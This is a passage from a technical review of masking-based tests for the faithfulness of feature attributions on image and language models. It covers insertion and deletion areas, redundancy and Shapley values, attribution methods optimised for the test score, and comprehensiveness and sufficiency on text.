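| Tiny ImageNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR both ranked the attributions in nearly the reverse order, with noisier ones scoring better. The plain removal result fits the finding that scattered holes confuse an ordinary network. The ROAR result is harder to explain, because Song and colleagues found that retraining favours compact maps. The outline of the Grad-CAM blob may have revealed the class.

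In three of the four rows, R-Fidelity recovered the order perfectly without fine-tuning. Much of the improvement on images therefore came from removing fewer features at random, and fine-tuning made a clear difference only in the hardest case. Fine-tuning helped more with boiler sensor readings in the test that removes unimportant features, where the correlation was 0.22 for plain removal, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. In the same test on images, all four methods recovered the order perfectly. On text, plain removal did about as well as the others.

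Comparing noisy copies of one attribution is also easier than comparing two different methods. A test could pass by detecting noise and still be biased toward smooth maps or fine ones. Random removal has a drawback too, since the order of the features within the top $s$ no longer affects the result at that size, and the tester has to compare several sizes to recover that order.

Fine-tuning also changes the network, though less than retraining from random weights does. Training on randomly masked inputs may make the network rely on more parts of the input. The attributions still describe the original network, so a method could score badly for correctly identifying the single small region that the original relied on.

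This mismatch disappears if the fine-tuned network is the one people use, because the attributions and the test then apply to the same model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes this approach with RoBERTa, a language model. It adds masked examples to the usual fine-tuning so that the finished model accepts masked text as normal input, and it reports no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. But whoever trains the model has to plan for this in advance, so the approach doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model.

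Zheng and colleagues recommend that auditors check how serious the problem is by measuring the model's accuracy while masking more and more of the input at random. If accuracy holds up well, a plain masking test is good enough. If it collapses, as it did for the ResNet50 that fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, they advise using a test designed for unfamiliar inputs.

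## Redundant features and scores optimised for the test

One ranking may not score best on both the keep test and the remove test, because a feature's value depends on which other features are visible. This is true even if the model handles masked inputs perfectly, so that every fall in its output reflects lost information. The conflict between the tests matters most when researchers build an attribution method to maximise the area score itself, as several groups now do.

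### Two copies of the same evidence

In a photograph of a car, either headlight may be enough for a network to recognise the car. Call the headlights A and B, and let C be a number plate that adds a little more evidence. The model's output is 1 if A or B is visible, and it gains 0.4 if C is visible. Two headlights are worth no more than one, so the output runs from 0 with everything hidden to 1.4 on the full photograph. These are the results of insertion and deletion for three orders (swapping A and B would change nothing):

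| Order | Insertion outputs | Insertion area | Deletion outputs | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 0, 1, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.033 | 1.4, 1.4, 1, 0 | 1.033 |
| A, B, C | 0, 1, 1, 1.4 | 0.900 | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.833 |
| C, A, B | 0, 0.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 0.833 | 1.4, 1, 1, 0 | 0.900 |

The order A, C, B has the best insertion area and the worst deletion area. The order A, B, C has the best deletion area and the second-best insertion area.

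Once headlight A is visible, adding B doesn't change the output, so the best insertion order leaves B until last. The best deletion order hides B straight after A, because the output can't fall below 1 until both headlights are hidden. This conflict can't arise in an additive model, because the insertion and deletion areas add up to the same total for every ranking.

Combining the two tests doesn't resolve the conflict. The symmetric relevance gain, which is the insertion area minus the deletion area, is 0.067 for A, B, C and exactly 0 for A, C, B. A random ranking also averages 0, so the best insertion order scores no better than chance. Yet A, C, B is the better ranking for finding the fewest features that let the network recognise the car, while A, B, C is better for stopping the network from recognising it.

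### When one ranking is best at every size

Møller and colleagues give a condition under which a single ranking is the best possible one for insertion at every step. Let $T_n^*$ be the set of $n$ features that gives the highest output when only those features are visible:

$$T_n^* = \arg\max_{|T| = n} v(T)$$

Monotonicity means that each best set contains the one before it, $T_n^* \subset T_{n+1}^*$. A ranking can then add the one new feature at each step and reach the highest possible output every time. No other ranking's curve rises above this one, so the area under it is the largest. Additive models always satisfy monotonicity, because their best $n$ features are the $n$ with the largest contributions.

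The headlight model also has a ranking that contains the best set of every size: A, C, B. The best single feature is A, and the best pair is A and C. If the rule changes so that the network needs both headlights to gain the 1, the best single feature becomes C, with an output of 0.4, and the best pair becomes A and B, with an output of 1. No ranking can put C first and also have A and B as its first two features. The order A, B, C has the largest area, 0.567, although it starts with a feature that does nothing on its own.

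Deletion has a separate condition, that the most damaging sets to remove are nested. In the original headlight model they aren't. The most damaging single removal is C, which lowers the output to 1, but the most damaging pair is A and B, which lowers it to 0.4. The order A, B, C scores best on total area, but C, A, B scores better after the first step, so a tester who stopped there would prefer it.

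Møller and colleagues concede that monotonicity is arguably unrealistic for many models, but reply that anyone who publishes a single heat map already assumes it, since otherwise each size would need its own map. That is a fair point, but the headlight model is monotone and still needs one map for insertion and another for deletion. They extend their argument to deletion using their identity between the insertion and deletion areas, which depends on removing the least relevant features first. For the order A, B, C, removing features that way gives an area of 0.9, the same as insertion, while the usual deletion test gives 0.833.

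### How interactions enter the area

Hama and colleagues derived a formula that shows exactly how redundancy affects the score. If $c_0, \dots, c_n$ are the outputs along an insertion curve, then

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} c_j = \sum_{u} \big(n - \lceil u \rceil + 1\big)\,\Delta_u$$

The sum on the right runs over all sets of features $u$, and $\lceil u \rceil$ is the position in the ranking of the set's last member, or 0 for the empty set. For the empty set, $\Delta_u$ is the fully masked output. For a single feature, it is the change in output from adding that feature alone. For a pair it is the interaction, meaning the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain:

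$$\Delta_{AB} = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

In the headlight model, $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are both 1, $\Delta_C$ is 0.4 and $\Delta_{AB}$ is −1. An interaction counts only from the step at which its last member appears. Moving B from second place to third removes both its +1 and the −1 interaction from one output, and these cancel. C moves up to second place and adds its 0.4 to one more output, which raises the sum of the outputs from 3.4 to 3.8.

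Deletion starts from the intact photograph. Hiding either headlight alone does not change the output, but hiding both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is again −1. The aim is a low curve, so this negative interaction should take effect as early as possible, rather than as late as possible as in insertion.

Interactions also move the score of a random ranking. In the same units, the average amount by which its insertion curve exceeds the straight line between the endpoints is

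$$\frac{n+1}{2}\sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \frac{1-|u|}{1+|u|}\,\Delta_u$$

where $|u|$ is the number of features in the set. Single features contribute nothing, and a negative interaction raises the curve. In the headlight model, a random ranking averages 0.922 on both tests, compared with 0.7 for the straight line. Random guessing therefore looks good on insertion and bad on deletion.

The same pattern appears in one of the paper's experiments, where a network predicts the combined mass of two electrons from 16 measurements. Only eight of these are independent, and the rest can be calculated from them. With the average event as the replacement, a random ranking scored +4.24 on insertion and −4.32 on deletion, after subtracting the straight line. According to the formula, this means negative interactions outweighed positive ones. Hama and colleagues add that the network never predicted a mass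 below zero, which left less room for deletion curves to fall than for insertion curves to rise.

Across events, the correlation between the Shapley ranking's insertion and deletion scores depended on the source of the replacement values. It was 0.82 when the values came from a similar event with a very different prediction, and −0.28 when they came from a random event. With random replacements, events with a good insertion score tended to have a poor deletion score.

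Redundancy may also make remove-and-retrain tests less sensitive. Hama and colleagues ran ROAR on the electron data and on house prices in Bangalore, removing the features ranked highest by Shapley values or Integrated Gradients. The retrained networks' errors grew almost linearly as features were removed, so removing the top-ranked features raised the error little more than removing the others. Either both methods had failed to find the important features, or the networks could reconstruct most features from the ones that remained.

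### Why exact Shapley values need not win

A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every order of adding the features, while the area depends only on the feature's effect in the one order being tested. Exact Shapley values therefore don't guarantee the best area.

*Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) computes Shapley values in an equivalent way that makes the loss of information easy to see. Each $\Delta_u$, which game theorists call a Harsanyi dividend, is split equally among the members of $u$. In the headlight model, A gets its own 1 and half of the −1 interaction, so it scores 0.5. B also scores 0.5, and C scores 0.4. In the version where the network needs both headlights, A and B have no effect alone and share an interaction of +1, so each scores 0.5 again. C's score is still 0.4.

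The two models have identical Shapley values, but the best insertion order is A, C, B for the first and A, B, C for the second, so no rule based only on Shapley values can give the best order for both. The second kind of interaction is common in language. Schnake and colleagues found that in "That was not bad", "not" and "bad" each had little effect on a sentiment model without the other, but a large effect together.

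Even when no features are tied, adding them from highest to lowest Shapley value can give lower intermediate outputs than another order. In an example from Hama and colleagues, three features have separate effects of 3, 2 and 1, and the first two have a negative interaction. If that interaction is −1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Adding the features in that order gives outputs of 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5, but adding the third feature before the second gives 0, 3, 4 and 4.5.

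They regard neither measure as wrong, since each answers a different question. The Shapley order is optimal not only for logistic regression but also for loglinear models and naive Bayes (a simple classifier that treats features as independent). *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) argues that the area should often be a useful way to score attributions for complex models too, because such simple models often perform well and complex ones will often make similar predictions.

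The electron experiment supports this. With only 16 features, Hama and colleagues could compute Shapley values exactly, using 65,536 model runs. Shapley values came first among seven rankings on both tests and with all three kinds of replacement. For the house prices they had to approximate Shapley values, and the approximations beat Integrated Gradients on insertion (0.628 against 0.572) but not clearly on deletion (0.423 against 0.422). These experiments compare existing methods, so they don't show how far the best one fell short of the best possible order.

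### Networks trained to maximise the area

With tens of thousands of pixels, no one can try every order. The method of Møller and colleagues, Ra-NEM, instead trains a second network to produce high-scoring rankings. The classifier stays frozen. The second network reads the classifier's internal activations and gives every pixel a score. For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Add random noise to the scores, so that training explores different orders.
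2. Choose a random number $k$, keep the $k$ highest-scored pixels and replace the rest.
3. Run the classifier on the masked image and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
4. Adjust the second network to raise that probability.

Doing this over many values of $k$ raises the whole insertion curve. Keeping or hiding a pixel is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, so step 4 uses the gradient of a smooth approximation. Training on 10,000 ImageNet photographs took about 12 minutes for a ResNet50.

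The researchers tested Ra-NEM and eight other methods on 1,000 different photographs and four classifiers. They define "faithfulness" as the insertion area minus the deletion area, using the standard blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. Of the two less familiar methods in the table, IBA limits how much information each part of the image can pass on, and NEMt is an earlier network trained to find one set of important pixels instead of ranking them all.

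| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | – | 0.455 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

Ra-NEM has the best average, but IBA's average leaves out the transformer because no version of IBA was available for it. Ra-NEM still leads on the three convolutional networks alone, with an average of 0.490. On VGG16 it came only fifth, well behind RISE. Training to maximise the area evidently fell well short of the maximum there, since RISE found much better rankings without any training. Møller and colleagues suspect that the second network sometimes picks the wrong region because it predicts each map in one pass, without checking it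 against the classifier.

Ra-NEM also trained on the kinds of replacement used in the tests. Each training batch used zeros, a blurred copy or random noise, and a follow-up check on ConvNeXt scored three methods with the same three replacements. Ra-NEM did best with all of them (0.429 with noise, 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blur), but this doesn't show how it would do with an unfamiliar replacement. RISE beat Integrated Gradients with all three replacements in this check but lost to it on the same classifier in the main test, perhaps because the main test mixes two replacements.

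Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence. A version of Ra-NEM trained only with noise scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost the same as the 0.468 of the version trained with all three replacements, so familiarity with the replacements explains little of Ra-NEM's success. Ra-NEM also did well when the top pixels were removed, although every training step had kept them and hidden the rest. On the ResNet50, the prediction changed after 16.8% of the image was replaced with zeros, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients.

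AHA, the method of Schinagl and colleagues, trains an attribution network on insertion and deletion together. They warn that optimising single pixels would let the network exploit fine-grained artefacts that target the classifier's weaknesses. To prevent this, AHA ranks square regions during training, varies the size and position of the grid, and penalises isolated peaks in the map. A user can also optimise the map further for a single photograph. On a vision transformer, three optimisation steps raised the insertion area from 0.611 to 0.649 and lowered the deletion area from 0.138 to 0.122.

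A method with a good area doesn't always do well on other measures. In the same comparison, an older method called MDA, which optimises the order of patches separately for each photograph, matched AHA's insertion area before the extra steps. But when the researchers multiplied each photograph by its map, so that low-scored parts went dark, the class score fell by 49% with MDA and by 16% with AHA. This measure depends on the size of the map's scores as well as their order, so it isn't a direct check on the ranking.

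### What happens inside the network

A network can give a masked photograph the right class for reasons unrelated to its original prediction. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, an untrained VGG16 classified 0.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. After a gradient search made changes to the photographs that were too small for people to notice, the same network classified 99.96% correctly. Optimising a mask is also a gradient search for an input with a high class score, so the mask could raise the score in the same way.

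Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, tested this by optimising the insertion curve as directly as they could. For each photograph, their method, EQO, searches for five nested masks that hide between 10% and 90% of the image. It optimises each mask to maximise the class logit, with a penalty for covering the wrong share of the image, and averages the five masks to get the ranking. These are some of the results for a ResNet50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, with zeros as the replacement. ClipGrad is their remedy, and $\rho$ is their measure of rerouting, where lower is better.

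| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Difference | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.642 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, looser rule | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.533 | 0.458 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, stricter rule | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.469 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.424 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.355 | 0.382 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.089 | 0.335 |

EQO had the best insertion area of all the methods in the study and the worst deletion area. Integrated Gradients ranked the opposite way on both. Redundant features could produce this pattern, but so could the shapes of the attribution maps, since scattered holes disrupt convolutional networks more than compact holes do.

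EQO's maps broke up into small fragments, and a test on an all-black picture suggests why they scored so well. Zhang and McMillan ran the search once for each class that the network didn't already predict for that picture. The masks could only blend black with the replacement, so the picture contained no evidence for any class. Even so, the search made the requested class the top prediction for 97.1% of classes on the ResNet50 and at least 92.8% on every other network they tried. The mask itself can evidently form a pattern that the network recognises.

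They call the wider problem pathway rerouting. The masked image gets the right output, but through internal features that didn't support the original prediction. To measure it, they look at the network's last block of channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern:

1. On the intact photograph, switch off the channel whose loss lowers the predicted class's probability most. Repeat until the probability has fallen by half.
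2. Run the insertion test with those channels still switched off.
3. Divide the resulting area by the ordinary insertion area. The ratio is $\rho$.

If the masked images rely on the same channels as the original, switching those channels off should remove most of the area. Existing methods kept less than half of it, while EQO kept 82% on the ResNet50 and 79% on VGG16. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 made almost no difference to any method, so the loss depends on which channels are switched off.

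A high $\rho$ doesn't prove that the network took another route. EQO raises the logit as high as it can, and a probability near its maximum could stay high even after the loss of channels that the network was using. But a second measure, the distance between the activations on the masked and original images, was unusually large for EQO. In the ResNet50's last block, the mean squared distance was 1.49 for EQO and 0.50 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. The black picture is more convincing than either measure, because it contains nothing for the search to find.

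ClipGrad changes the search, using one of two rules, and leaves the classifier unchanged. Let $h$ be an internal activation on the original photograph and $\tilde{h}$ the same activation on the masked one. The stricter rule sets the gradient to zero at every layer wherever the next update would move $\tilde{h}$ further from $h$. The looser rule only stops the search from switching on units that were inactive on the original. Both rules lowered $\rho$ to the level of existing methods and reduced the success rate on the black picture to 0.1%.

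Insertion areas also fell but stayed above those of the existing methods. The best of these scored 0.566 on the ResNet50, and EQO had scored 0.283 higher. With the looser rule the gain was 0.060, so about four fifths of the improvement depended on changes that ClipGrad blocks.

Subtracting the deletion area doesn't expose the problem, because unconstrained EQO still has the highest difference in the table. Measuring $\rho$ alone isn't enough either. A third version of ClipGrad had an unremarkable $\rho$ of 0.424 on VGG16 but succeeded on the black picture for 95.2% of classes. On a vision transformer, EQO scored 0.453 on a version of $\rho$ that hides image patches instead of channels. This was slightly better than two established methods, although EQO succeeded on the black picture for 99.5% of classes.

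### The area as a definition or as a sign

Whether EQO's high scores are a success depends on what the area is for. Møller and colleagues assume that faithfulness, as defined by these curves, is desirable, so they see optimising the curves as the principled approach and older methods as indirect attempts to solve the same problem. A ranking with a larger area keeps more of the prediction with the same number of pixels, and this is true of the model regardless of how the search found the ranking. Such a ranking may be enough for a developer who wants the smallest part of an image that still triggers a class.

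The problem with this definition is that it makes faithfulness depend on every setting of the test. A ranking is faithful only for a particular replacement of the masked features, and in the headlight model the most faithful ranking for insertion is the least faithful for deletion.

Others treat the area as only a sign of faithfulness. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* argues that masking tests assume features act independently, which is true only of additive models. It also argues that nobody can yet check directly whether explanations of deep networks are faithful, and advises researchers not to claim that theirs are. If the area is only a sign, a method that optimises it can score well without being faithful. Grad-CAM wasn't designed to maximise the insertion area, so a high score is some evidence that it found pixels the network relies on. EQO would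 get a high score from any pattern that raises the output, so the same score is weaker evidence. Developers of text models face the same problem when they tune a method to a benchmark.

Schinagl and colleagues take a middle position. They optimise the areas but call them proxies, limit what the search can exploit, and report results on measures that AHA didn't train on, including ROAD. None of the checks on Ra-NEM compare the classifier's activations on masked and original photographs, so they don't show whether Ra-NEM reroutes as EQO does. It may have less opportunity to do so, because one network produces the maps for all photographs and can't search for a special pattern on each.

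The internal checks also depend on a definition, because Zhang and McMillan take the computation on the original photograph as the standard. Every masked image changes the activations to some extent, and they acknowledge that $\rho$ can rank methods but doesn't show how much change is too much. Their remedy, ClipGrad, optimises one of their measures by holding the activations close to their original values, so a small distance between activations is not independent evidence in its favour. They therefore rely on $\rho$, which ClipGrad doesn't optimise, to test whether the prediction still depends on the original channels.

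## Masking tests for text and language models

Testers can run the keep and remove tests on text by masking words instead of pixels, but they can't blur a sentence. Blurring an image averages neighbouring colours to produce new ones, and averaging words such as "good" and "film" doesn't produce another word. Testers therefore have to delete or replace words, and either can change what the rest of the sentence means.

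### Ways to hide a word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Suppose a tester wants to hide "not" in "The acting is not very good". These are the usual options:

| Treatment of "not" | Effect on grammar | Effect on position |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning | Later tokens move up one place |
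| Replace it with a mask token | Leaves a marked gap | None |
| Replace it with a padding or unknown-word token | Puts a symbol mid-sentence that rarely belongs there | None |
| Set its embedding to zero | Leaves a slot whose numbers match no word | None |
| Stop other tokens from drawing on it | Leaves an invisible gap | None |
| Fill in another word, such as "always" | May read well, but adds new content | None if one token replaces one token |

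Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, made an early comparison of five such treatments. They hid a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained partly by guessing masked words, and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least with two treatments, stopping other tokens from drawing on the hidden ones and replacing the hidden ones with the mask token. The better of these beat the third-best treatment by up to 5.5 points. Replacing hidden tokens with zero embeddings was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token.

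Averaging over words proposed by another language model, the text version of inpainting, was often more than 10 points worse than the best treatment. The argument for inpainting depends on perfect models, and this result suggests that the models used were far from perfect.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Studies of text usually report two scores, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, used to measure faithfulness. If $T$ is a set of top-ranked tokens and $v$ is the probability of the class predicted on the full text, then

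$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(D) - v(D \setminus T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(D) - v(T)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop when the top tokens disappear, so it is one point of a remove test, and a good attribution makes it high. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top tokens remain, so it is one point of a keep test. Despite the name, a good attribution makes it low. (Some papers reverse the sign.)

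In an invented example, a model gives "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 90% probability of being positive, and an attribution ranks "superb" and "but" highest. Deleting those two words leaves "The plot is thin the acting is", which gets 30%, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. Keeping only those two words leaves "but superb", which gets 85%, so sufficiency is 0.05. If that fragment had received 95%, sufficiency would have been −0.05.

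On an additive model, the two scores always add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, for the same reason that the keep and remove areas have a fixed sum, so either score determines the other. Negation and words like "but" make language far from additive, so both scores are worth reporting.

DeYoung and colleagues score a whole ranking by averaging over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Four of these five cuts fall in the first fifth of the ranking, so the average depends more on the top tokens than an area computed from evenly spaced cuts would. The cuts also suit long texts better than short ones. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the average text has 16 tokens, and 5% of that is less than one token.

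Their results on e-SNLI show why a random ranking is as useful a baseline for text as for images. Attention weights, which record how much the model draws on each token, scored better than random on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.583 against 0.487). LIME was best on both, with 0.437 and 0.389.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, use the comparison with random tokens as the score. They keep the 20% of tokens ranked highest by the attribution and compute a win rate, the share of 50 random sets of the same size that preserve the prediction less well. Chance would give a win rate of 50%. They tested attention and gradients on seven language models and four English datasets. When they deleted the other tokens, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 cases, 14 of them for gradients. Some of these were less than two points below 50%,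 so "no better than random" describes them more accurately than "worse than random".

They then repeated the test, replacing the hidden tokens with tokens from other examples, which preserves the length of the text. For attention in Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. On long movie reviews it rose from 71.3% to 91.8%, probably because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves a very strange text. These are extreme cases, and the change moved only five of the 28 attention comparisons across the 55% win rate that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence.

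For GPT-2, which writes text from left to right and was never trained to fill masked gaps, attention's win rate was 59.8% when tokens were deleted but about 13% when they were replaced with unknown-word or padding tokens. Part of that drop may come from the formula, which counts a tie as a loss. If the replacement tokens push the model towards the same output whatever else remains, even a good attribution will rarely win. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found no difference between removing and masking tokens across models with different kinds of pretraining, so the GPT-2 result may not be typical.

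### Training on masked text

Hase and colleagues give a more specific version of the out-of-distribution objection. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, and a tester then replaces a word with the mask token. The model now receives the same input whatever the word was. BERT's earlier training included the mask token, but never with a sentiment label, so its answer and the resulting drop in confidence depend on arbitrary factors such as the classifier's random starting weights. An attribution's score therefore partly reflects the random seed, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

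To remedy this, they add a masked copy of every training example, with the same label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens left visible. This lowered average accuracy over six datasets by 0.7 points. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the treatments they retested almost disappeared.

The attributions often scored worse on the new models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, one method tried random sets of tokens and kept the best one. Its comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues explain that tokens whose removal sends a model's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find if the model has never seen text with tokens removed. The ranking also changed. On SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, LIME rose from seventh to fourth of eight methods on sufficiency, although its score got worse. The original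 ranking therefore depended partly on how the model happened to react to masked text.

### Scores that depend on the model

That dependence also leaves the benchmark open to manipulation. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can improve greatly while a model's predictions and explanations on ordinary text stay the same. Partial texts look different from ordinary ones, so a model's behaviour on partial texts can change without affecting how it handles ordinary text. In their experiments, even random explanations on altered models outscored real attributions on unaltered ones. This goes further than optimising an attribution for the test, because the scores improve without any change to the explanations.

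Raw scores can mislead when compared across models, even when nobody is gaming them. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses small example models to show that the best and worst possible scores differ between models. (AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the name DeYoung and colleagues use for their averages.) For instance, redundant clues limit how quickly even the best ranking can lower a model's confidence. The paper proposes rescaling each score by the model's own best and worst possible scores, but finding these takes a lot of computation.

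### Keeping the same amount of text

An ordinary masking test hides the same number of tokens for every attribution. Some tests for language models don't, because they treat the scores as probabilities. In the soft tests that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding, which is otherwise set to zero. These tests use the size of the scores as well as their order, and are meant to be gentler than removing whole tokens by rank.

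The soft tests compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after masking. Let $H_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance between the two sets of probabilities when high-scored tokens tend to stay, $H_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they tend to go, and $H_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

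Soft-NS corresponds to sufficiency and Soft-NC to comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) point out that an attribution with a higher average score keeps more of the text, so it can do better on Soft-NS without being more faithful. On movie reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept an expected 80 words, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. The Soft-NS result was 0.132 for random scores and 0.089 for Integrated Gradients. The effect is harder to see in Soft-NC, where both got 0.005 even though the random scores removed over four times as many words.

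Their fix raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average score equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 average 0.42. With $\alpha = ½$ they become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6 and have the same order. Every attribution now keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve, calling the new tests π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. One limitation is that a score of zero stays at zero under any positive power, so if half the tokens score zero, the average can't rise above 0.5.

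The Grad-ELLM paper compared nine attributions on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, including its own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. The tests used two sets of movie reviews, BoolQ, and two tasks with free-form answers, Wikipedia biographies and questions about short stories. The paper also ran classical deletion and insertion on the three classification datasets, in steps of 5% of tokens. Because these curves tracked how often the prediction flipped, a high deletion area and a low insertion area are good, the reverse of the usual convention.

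These are averages for Llama. DeepLIFT is related to LRP, and Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting each token's internal values to zero. The fourth column averages the published results, excluding BoolQ.

| Method | π-Soft-NS | π-Soft-NC | π-Soft-NC without BoolQ | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.550 | 0.269 | 0.175 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.552 | 0.266 | 0.142 |
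| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.542 | 0.245 | 0.153 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.567 | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.568 | 0.286 | 0.150 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.502 | 0.231 | 0.213 |

Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC on both models, but the evidence for it is weak. On Mistral it led DeepLIFT by only 0.003. On Llama its lead comes from BoolQ, where scores ran from about 1.6 to 2.4 because removing some of the text shifted the output more than zeroing all of it. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM comes fourth. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also set the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines to whatever scored best.

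In the classical tests, Grad-ELLM came third on deletion and seventh of nine on insertion. Huang and Chan think its scores are so evenly spread that a little noise changes the order of the tokens, which matters more in a test based on ranking. That explanation is plausible, though the classical tests also separated real attributions from random ones more reliably. Every gradient-based method beat random scores on average in both tests and on both models, whereas random scores had the best π-Soft-NC of all nine on one of Mistral's movie-review datasets. Controlling the amount of text makes a test fairer in one respect, but doesn't guarantee that it can distinguish good attributions from bad ones.

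Zeroing a word also makes a language model recalculate how much attention each remaining word gets. To separate this effect from the loss of the word itself, Huang and Chan repeated the test with the attention weights from the original text held fixed. Grad-ELLM then fell from first to seventh on π-Soft-NC for Llama, and Value Zeroing came first.

The amount of hidden text can also differ when explanations come in different units, because the top five phrases contain more tokens than the top five single words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) takes extra words until the number of hidden tokens matches, and also compares the explanations with a random choice of about the same size.

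### When the output is a generated text

A classifier has one output per class, but a language model writes its answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token at a time. The probability of the whole answer is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Testers usually hide part of the prompt and recalculate this sum for the original answer. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, warns against letting the model write a new answer, because that answers a different question. A new answer could also differ in wording but not in meaning. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of deletion curve, and notes that many testers keep the length stable by replacing tokens instead of deleting them.

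The answer's earlier words complicate the test. If a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help it predict "noir", although the meaning comes from "black". Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to 120 short questions and found that the model's earlier output received 29% of the total absolute score, compared with 25% for the question. A test of a prompt attribution should therefore hide only prompt tokens. The earlier output stays visible and can still reveal later words, such as a name the answer has already mentioned, so the curve may fall less than expected.

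The choice between logit, probability and log-probability matters here too. Nguyen explained the same tokens with all three, and the rank correlations between the resulting prompt rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62. The lowest correlation was between probability and log-probability, even though each always rises with the other. At any single input, their gradients differ only by a positive factor, so they rank the features identically. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and the factor changes along that path, so the final rankings can differ.

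A model may also be able to produce the answer without the prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that removing the top-ranked sentences had a limited effect for every method, because models can write plausible text from memory.

*Saliency-R1* deals with a similar problem in a model that answers questions about images. Many words in a caption, such as "a" and "of", are easy to guess without looking at the image. The rescaling described earlier cancels out what the model could guess from language alone by setting the score to 0 for a blank image and 100 for the full one. Suppose the average log-likelihood of the original answer is −0.5 with the full image, −2.5 with a blank one and −1.3 with part of the image hidden. The score is then 100 × 1.2 / 2.0 = 60, meaning that 60% of what the image contributed remains.

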